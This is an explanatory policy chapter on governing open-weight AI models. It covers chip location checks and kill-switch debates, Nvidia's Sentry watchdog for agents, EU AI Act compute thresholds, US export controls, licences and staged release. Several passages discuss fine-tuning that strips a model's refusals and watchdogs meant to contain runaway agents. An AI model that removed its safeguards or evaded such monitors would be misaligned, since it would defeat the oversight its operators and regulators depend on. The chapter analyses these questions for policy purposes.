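In August 2025, Nvidia cited the Clipper chip as a warning against building backdoors into hardware. China's internet regulator had just summoned the company over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and members of the US Congress had proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. In a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's GPUs did not and should not contain kill switches or backdoors. He argued that such features would create permanent weaknesses for hackers and hostile states to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. He rejected the comparison with phones that their owners can find or erase remotely, because the owner controls those functions. He preferred monitoring and repair software that works with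 the customer's knowledge and consent.

His strongest point is that a company can correct faulty software in days but may have to replace a chip with faulty circuits. This argument applies less well to flexHEG, whose rules can change and whose design would be public, and hardly at all to a chip that only reports its location. A government could also require a documented off-switch without secret access to data, though Reber's post treats an off-switch and a backdoor as much the same thing. Even a documented off-switch would be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it.

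Nvidia also had commercial reasons to object. Foreign customers might avoid chips that the US government could disable, and China's regulator had just suggested that the H20 was such a chip. But O'Gara and colleagues think manufacturers could benefit too. If governments could verify where chips were and what they were doing, they might relax export controls and let Nvidia sell to more countries.

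A year later, Nvidia released Sentry, its watchdog for AI agents. This is consistent with Reber's position, because the customer buys the processor, decides whether to use Sentry and sets its rules. Technically, though, Sentry resembles what Nvidia's critics want. It runs on a DPU on the path between an agent and its model, and Petrie and Aarne consider network hardware in such a position one of the best places for a retrofitted guarantee processor. The same equipment could in principle serve the customer or act as a guarantee processor, depending on who signs the rules.

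| | Watchdog chosen by the customer | Check required by a government |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Sentry | FlexHEG with rules set by states |
| Who sets the rules | The machine's operator | A regulator or several governments |
| The operator's own runaway agent | Can stop it, if the watchdog recognises the problem | Can stop it only if it breaks a general rule |
| A person misusing an open model | No effect, because that person needn't install it | Some effect on new chips, none on old ones |
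| If the controller makes a mistake | One operator's work stops | Many operators' work may stop |

The voluntary watchdog is clearly better for a company that wants to contain its own agents, since the company can write rules that fit the job and correct them the same day. A mandate has an advantage only with people who would refuse a watchdog, and that advantage would be small for many years because they could use older chips.

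A government could also require attestation only from companies that rent out powerful machines. These companies already know their customers and can refuse them, and a few large companies could replace their equipment faster than millions of private owners could. The requirement would not need a remote off-switch in anyone's chip. It would cover people who rent a server to run a model like Mistral Large 4, but not people who own their server or whose model fits on a gaming graphics card.

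## The EU AI Act and US export controls

The law can apply to people whom filters and chips cannot stop, as long as a court or regulator can find someone to hold responsible. After a developer publishes a model's weights, the responsible party could be the developer, the site that distributes them, someone who modifies them, or the person who runs the model. The European Union's rules fall mostly on the developer. The United States has no general federal law on AI models and has relied heavily on export controls, which do little to restrict anything already public.

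### The EU's exemptions for open models

The EU AI Act (2024) places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The provider is normally the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even if its headquarters are elsewhere. The European Commission, in its July 2025 guidelines, treats uploading weights to a public download site as putting the model on the market. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

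Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties. If the provider is outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. The exemption makes sense because such a provider has already published much of what the documents would contain. But the weights don't reveal the training data, so the copyright policy and the summary are still required.

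To qualify, the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The Apache and MIT licences allow all three. The guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or require a separate agreement for some commercial uses, so Mistral's licence for Large 4 probably doesn't qualify.

The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, roughly those that match the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must test them, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Outsiders can examine a published model, which can replace some documentation but not testing before release. The security requirement is much less useful after release, because anyone can download the weights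 without stealing them.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model, because the program also has to work out how to adjust each weight:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model with 52 billion active parameters, like Mistral Large 4, would reach the threshold after training on about 32 trillion tokens. One with 3 billion, like the Qwen model that fits on a gaming card, would need about 556 trillion. A small model could therefore catch up with last year's best models and still fall far below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model anyway, but it has to make the case based on the model's capabilities or number of users. Above the threshold, it is up to the provider to argue that its model is not dangerous enough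 to be designated.

### Modified models

Suppose a Chinese company trains an open-weight model called Heron, with 40 billion active parameters, on 50 trillion tokens. Training takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the Act presumes systemic risk and the company gets no exemption, even if it releases Heron under an MIT licence.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies Heron becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, here 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations instead. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for what it changed.

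Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than the threshold. The further training in *Deep Ignorance* ran to 305 million tokens, well beyond what trained refusals usually withstand. The same training on Heron would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/55,000 of the threshold. So a person who removes Heron's refusals and publishes the result would not normally become a provider.

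The Commission had good reason to set the threshold high, because thousands of companies adapt open models to their own data and few could afford to evaluate a frontier model each time. But computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. A hospital that trains Heron extensively on medical records could come closer to the threshold than someone who modifies it in an afternoon to help with cyberattacks.

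### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce the model's risks, restrict the model's availability on the EU market, and withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

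An open model is easier to evaluate than a closed one, because the Commission's experts can download it and test altered copies without waiting for access, but it is much harder to recall. If the Commission ordered Heron off the market, its developer could delete its download page, stop offering the model to European customers and ask other sites to remove their copies. But it could not delete the copy on a laptop in Lyon, which would keep working. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties it places on users.

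The threat of a restriction can still give a company that wants European customers a reason to test its model properly before release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse after release, and encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that build on them. The threat is weaker for a developer that gives its weights away and has no staff, assets or paying customers in Europe.

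The web version of *Beyond the binary*, a Centre for Future Generations report by Özcan and colleagues, also raises the concern that regulators could examine closed models rigorously while similarly capable open ones get little scrutiny. It calls for the evaluators working with the EU's AI Office to develop tests specifically for open weights. An obvious test would be to remove Heron's refusals and measure what it can then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

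### Published weights in US export law

The US Export Administration Regulations control the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical information to foreign countries and foreign nationals. They generally don't apply to published software and technology, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting it on an open website counts as publishing. An American company that publishes model weights this way normally needs no export licence, even though people in Russia or China can download them.

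The exception for published weights can penalise caution. Export rules may apply to each foreign recipient if a developer shares weights only with vetted security researchers, but not if it publishes the same weights for everyone. The government could narrow the exception for dangerous models. In 2020 the Commerce Department did this for files that let a 3D printer or machine tool make a gun, which remain controlled even after someone posts them online.

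In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control weights directly through its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not cover published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the administration was not enforcing those controls in June 2026.

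*The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum post with the same title as Gomes's paper on chips, objects that this exclusion left most open-source AI development outside the export regime. The gap is real, but requiring a licence makes sense only while a developer can still withhold the weights. To cover open weights, the rule would have had to stop developers from publishing them.

The government later showed that it could restrict access to closed models after their release. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic in a private letter that the company needed a licence to make Fable 5 and Mythos 5 available to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time and so switched the models off for all customers. According to the National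 Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the government allowed certain trusted partners to regain access on 26 June, and Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards.

Four days after the June letter, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, a model the US government could not switch off. The government had put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025. That listing restricts what Americans may export to the company, but it doesn't stop them from downloading the models the company releases. An American business could still break export law with a Chinese model by sending controlled technical data to a service hosted in China. If it ran a downloaded copy on its own server, the data would not have to leave the country.

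Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. American measures in 2026 applied to hosted services, chips and rented computing power, all of which a company can refuse to supply. For example, Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that since 19 November exporters have needed a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The licence requirement could delay the next Chinese open model, since developers need large clusters for training, but it does not restrict the use of GLM-5.3, which needs only one server to run.

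Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims and focusing more on the firms that provide access to models. Those firms can at least see who their customers are, but they can't do much about a determined user who can run a model without a host.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced AI chips to be able to detect whether the chips have been smuggled to places such as China. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) records that members of the House introduced it in May 2025 and that a committee approved it 42–0. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for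 half a century.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June, gives the Commerce Department a year to require such a mechanism on chips sent abroad. The options include periodic audits, location checks, and regular confirmation by a trusted company that it still controls the chips. Commerce could keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. It could also waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and further conditions were met. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the bill changed little before it was added to the defence package.

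The text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (limits on where a chip will work) or hardware changes. It also does not direct Commerce to apply the rules to chips inside the United States or to chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres. The rules would therefore not cover a gaming card, even if its owner lived abroad. The mechanism would show where a chip is but, unlike the guarantee processors researchers have proposed, would not check what the chip runs.

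In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the bill as slow and easy to evade. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating items elsewhere first, so she wants inspections at random or at very short notice. She also notes that the original bill required the basic mechanisms within 180 days, not a year, and that stronger ones might not become compulsory until about four years after the law passes. Rehman says she has no legal expertise, but the deadlines are easy to check against the bill's text, and they leave time for several generations of open models to come out.

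In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, gave a different account to MIT Technology Review. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could implement the checks, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

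Nvidia's own products soon made Foster's account more believable. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to adopt Fleet Intelligence, software that can track the chips' location for US government audits. In 2025, Nvidia had argued for monitoring that customers know about and consent to. Customers will know about this software, but their consent means less because they can't buy the chips without it.

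### Bills aimed at models

Several proposals in Congress concern the models themselves. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. According to Kasanmascheff, a House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would instead set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws at least as protective. A power to block releases could stop an American company from publishing dangerous weights, but not prevent a release in Beijing or retrieve weights that are already public.

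Other lawmakers want to reduce the use of Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems, government contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Al-Ahed News' *US Lawmakers Push to Ban Chinese AI Models in Federal Systems*. A September Lawfare article also mentioned liability for companies that host Chinese models, and the Treasury secretary's remark that sanctions were "on the table".

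A ban on federal use could protect the government from a model with hidden flaws or biases. The ban is unlikely to reduce misuse, because it would not apply to criminals outside government. Making hosts liable would have more effect on people who need a rented server, but it would also affect the start-ups and researchers who use the same hosts.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that a general ban on downloading Chinese models could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech (Outlook India, *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*). A federal appeals court decided in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Weights are less obviously speech, because nobody writes them or can read them as an argument or an instruction. Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*,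 but even so wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. That seems wise, since a court might strike down a system without them just when the government needed it.

A commentator in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but thinks their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. The EU takes roughly this approach to models with systemic risk.

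### Who is responsible for Heron

Suppose the Chinese company now publishes Heron, an American site hosts a copy, and a programmer removes the model's refusals and uploads the altered version. Someone in Lyon or Ohio downloads that version, runs it at home and uses it to break into a company's network.

| Step | Responsible in the EU | Responsible in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes Heron | The company, as provider of a model with systemic risk | Nobody under export law, though the government could try sanctions |
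| A site hosts a copy | The company remains the provider; the site must act on illegal content once it knows about it | Probably nobody, because the weights are public and federal law generally shields sites from liability for users' uploads |
| A programmer publishes a version without refusals | Usually nobody under the AI Act, because the change takes too little computation | Usually nobody under export law |
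| Someone runs that version at home | Nobody under the AI Act, if the use is purely personal | Nobody under export law |
| That person breaks into a network | The attacker, under criminal law | The attacker, under criminal law |

Criminal law might also apply to the programmer, but prosecutors would generally have to prove that the programmer intended to help with a crime. Someone who publishes an altered model for anyone to use can plausibly deny having a particular crime in mind.

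The danger rises most sharply when the programmer publishes the altered version, but neither the AI Act nor export law normally makes anyone responsible for publishing it. The EU could extend some duties to people who distribute versions of systemic-risk models with the safeguards deliberately removed. The rule would need an exception for researchers and defenders, who sometimes need such models. It would also have to distinguish deliberate removal from the accidental weakening that ordinary fine-tuning can cause.

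Punishing the attacker doesn't restrict people who use Heron lawfully, but it deters only those who expect investigators to find them. An attacker in a country that doesn't cooperate with foreign police has little to fear.

### Llama and licences that forbid uses

Contracts could in theory fill some of these gaps. Meta's licence for Llama forbids military use and espionage, among other things. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta said any such use was unauthorised. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged military use as evidence that licence terms are often hard to enforce.

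The breach was unusually easy to discover because the researchers had described their work in a published paper. Even so, Meta could not take the model back, and a lawsuit against a Chinese military institute would have had little chance of success. A few days after the report, Meta announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. Until then, the ban on military use had constrained those who respected Meta's terms, but it apparently had not stopped the researchers in China.

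Companies with something to lose are more likely to comply with licence terms. Meta's Llama 4 licence doesn't grant EU-based companies rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A large European manufacturer would probably obey, because a rival, a former employee or an auditor might expose a violation, but a person who downloads a copy at home can ignore the clause.

EU law gives developers a reason to avoid licence terms that restrict who may use a model or for what. Such terms can disqualify the model from the open-source exemption, although the Commission's guidelines seem to leave room for narrow and proportionate safety restrictions. Models with systemic risk don't get the exemption anyway, so the incentive mainly affects developers of smaller models, who have fewer obligations if they choose a permissive licence.

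### Moderation by download sites

A download site can act faster than a court and needs no proof that anyone has broken a licence. Hugging Face lets developers require users to share their contact details or wait for approval before they can download a model. It can also remove a model. In June 2022 it blocked access to GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board, but people could still find copies on other sites.

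Removing a model from hosting sites probably has more effect when it is an altered version than when it is a famous original. Thousands of people may have saved GLM-5.3 on its first day, but far fewer will have saved a particular version without refusals. If sites removed such versions within hours, an inexperienced user would have to find a less familiar source or learn to make one. This would lower *r* in the earlier formula, the probability that someone refused by a closed model gets what they want from an open one.

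Sites have trouble finding the right models to remove. An altered copy looks much like any other fine-tuned model, and no site can thoroughly test millions of them. Moderators can look for uploaders who advertise that the safeguards are missing, but uploaders can stop advertising it. Removing every such model would also take them away from security teams that face the problem Hugging Face itself had in July.

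### Staged and tiered release

In a staged release, a developer gives access to more people over time. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing a small version in February and increasingly large ones until it released the full model in November. OpenAI said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By that time, two graduate students had built and published a version of about the same size. The delay gave OpenAI time to study the risks but could not have kept the capability private for much longer.

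The delays in 2026 were shorter. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and Mistral offered a preview of Large 4 for about three weeks. Two weeks may be enough for software maintainers to fix a few serious flaws that the model has found, if the developer shares them, but it isn't enough for hospitals and small companies to install all the fixes.

A tiered release keeps some models restricted permanently. Toh and Jain propose that anyone could download models meant for learning, without giving a name. Users of more capable models, meant for research and development, might have to register, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models, with no public weights. An independent body would rate each system's capability, autonomy, area of use, and purpose and safety record, and the highest rating would decide the tier:

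tier = max(capability, autonomy, area of use, purpose and safety)

A model that scored 2 for capability but 3 for autonomy, because it could pursue a task for days without supervision, would belong in tier 3. That is a sensible precaution for a complete product, but open weights are only one component. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger comes from the software that turns a model into an agent. Anyone could add such software to a tier 2 model after downloading it. The regulator would therefore have to either put the model in tier 3 from the start, because of what somebody might build with it, or accept that its tier 2 rating will soon be wrong.

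Restricted weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone posted the weights on a public message board. If thousands of users were approved, any one of them could leak the weights or have them stolen from an insecure computer.

The burden on lawful users begins immediately. An article on Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check their customers' identities, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. The same objection applies to the upper tiers of Toh and Jain's system. A large laboratory can hire someone to fill in the forms, but a student in Nairobi or an activist hiding from a government may be unable to register at all. Foerster says academics who study offensive security already find it much harder to get special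 access to closed models than those who study defence.

A tiered system also depends on what other countries do. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4 closed and flagged potentially high risks from biological and other weapons, while DeepSeek published R1, which scored higher on combined benchmarks in July 2025. The benchmarks don't measure those dangers, but they show how little one developer's caution may achieve. Another Just Security article warns that if the United States stopped releasing open models, governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere would build on Chinese ones.

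Suppose five countries could each produce a model like Heron, and each had a 90 per cent chance of keeping a promise not to publish it. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all five kept it would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. One release would be enough to make the model available everywhere. The agreement could still have been useful, because if the country that broke it was a year behind the leaders, the others would have had a year to prepare.

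China may restrict its own models. In July 2026 its commerce ministry was reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on sending weights abroad, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. Xi Jinping reaffirmed his support for open-source AI that month, but in October the government proposed new export controls. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the proposal as Beijing's way of showing that it can stop the releases, though it isn't doing so now.

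Such controls would partly answer the objection about countries that don't take part, since most of the strongest open models come from China. But Beijing could lift them whenever it wanted more influence abroad, and it might allow the release of a dangerous model while holding back a commercially valuable one. Developers in other countries could also keep publishing weights, as Mistral did with Large 4 that same month.
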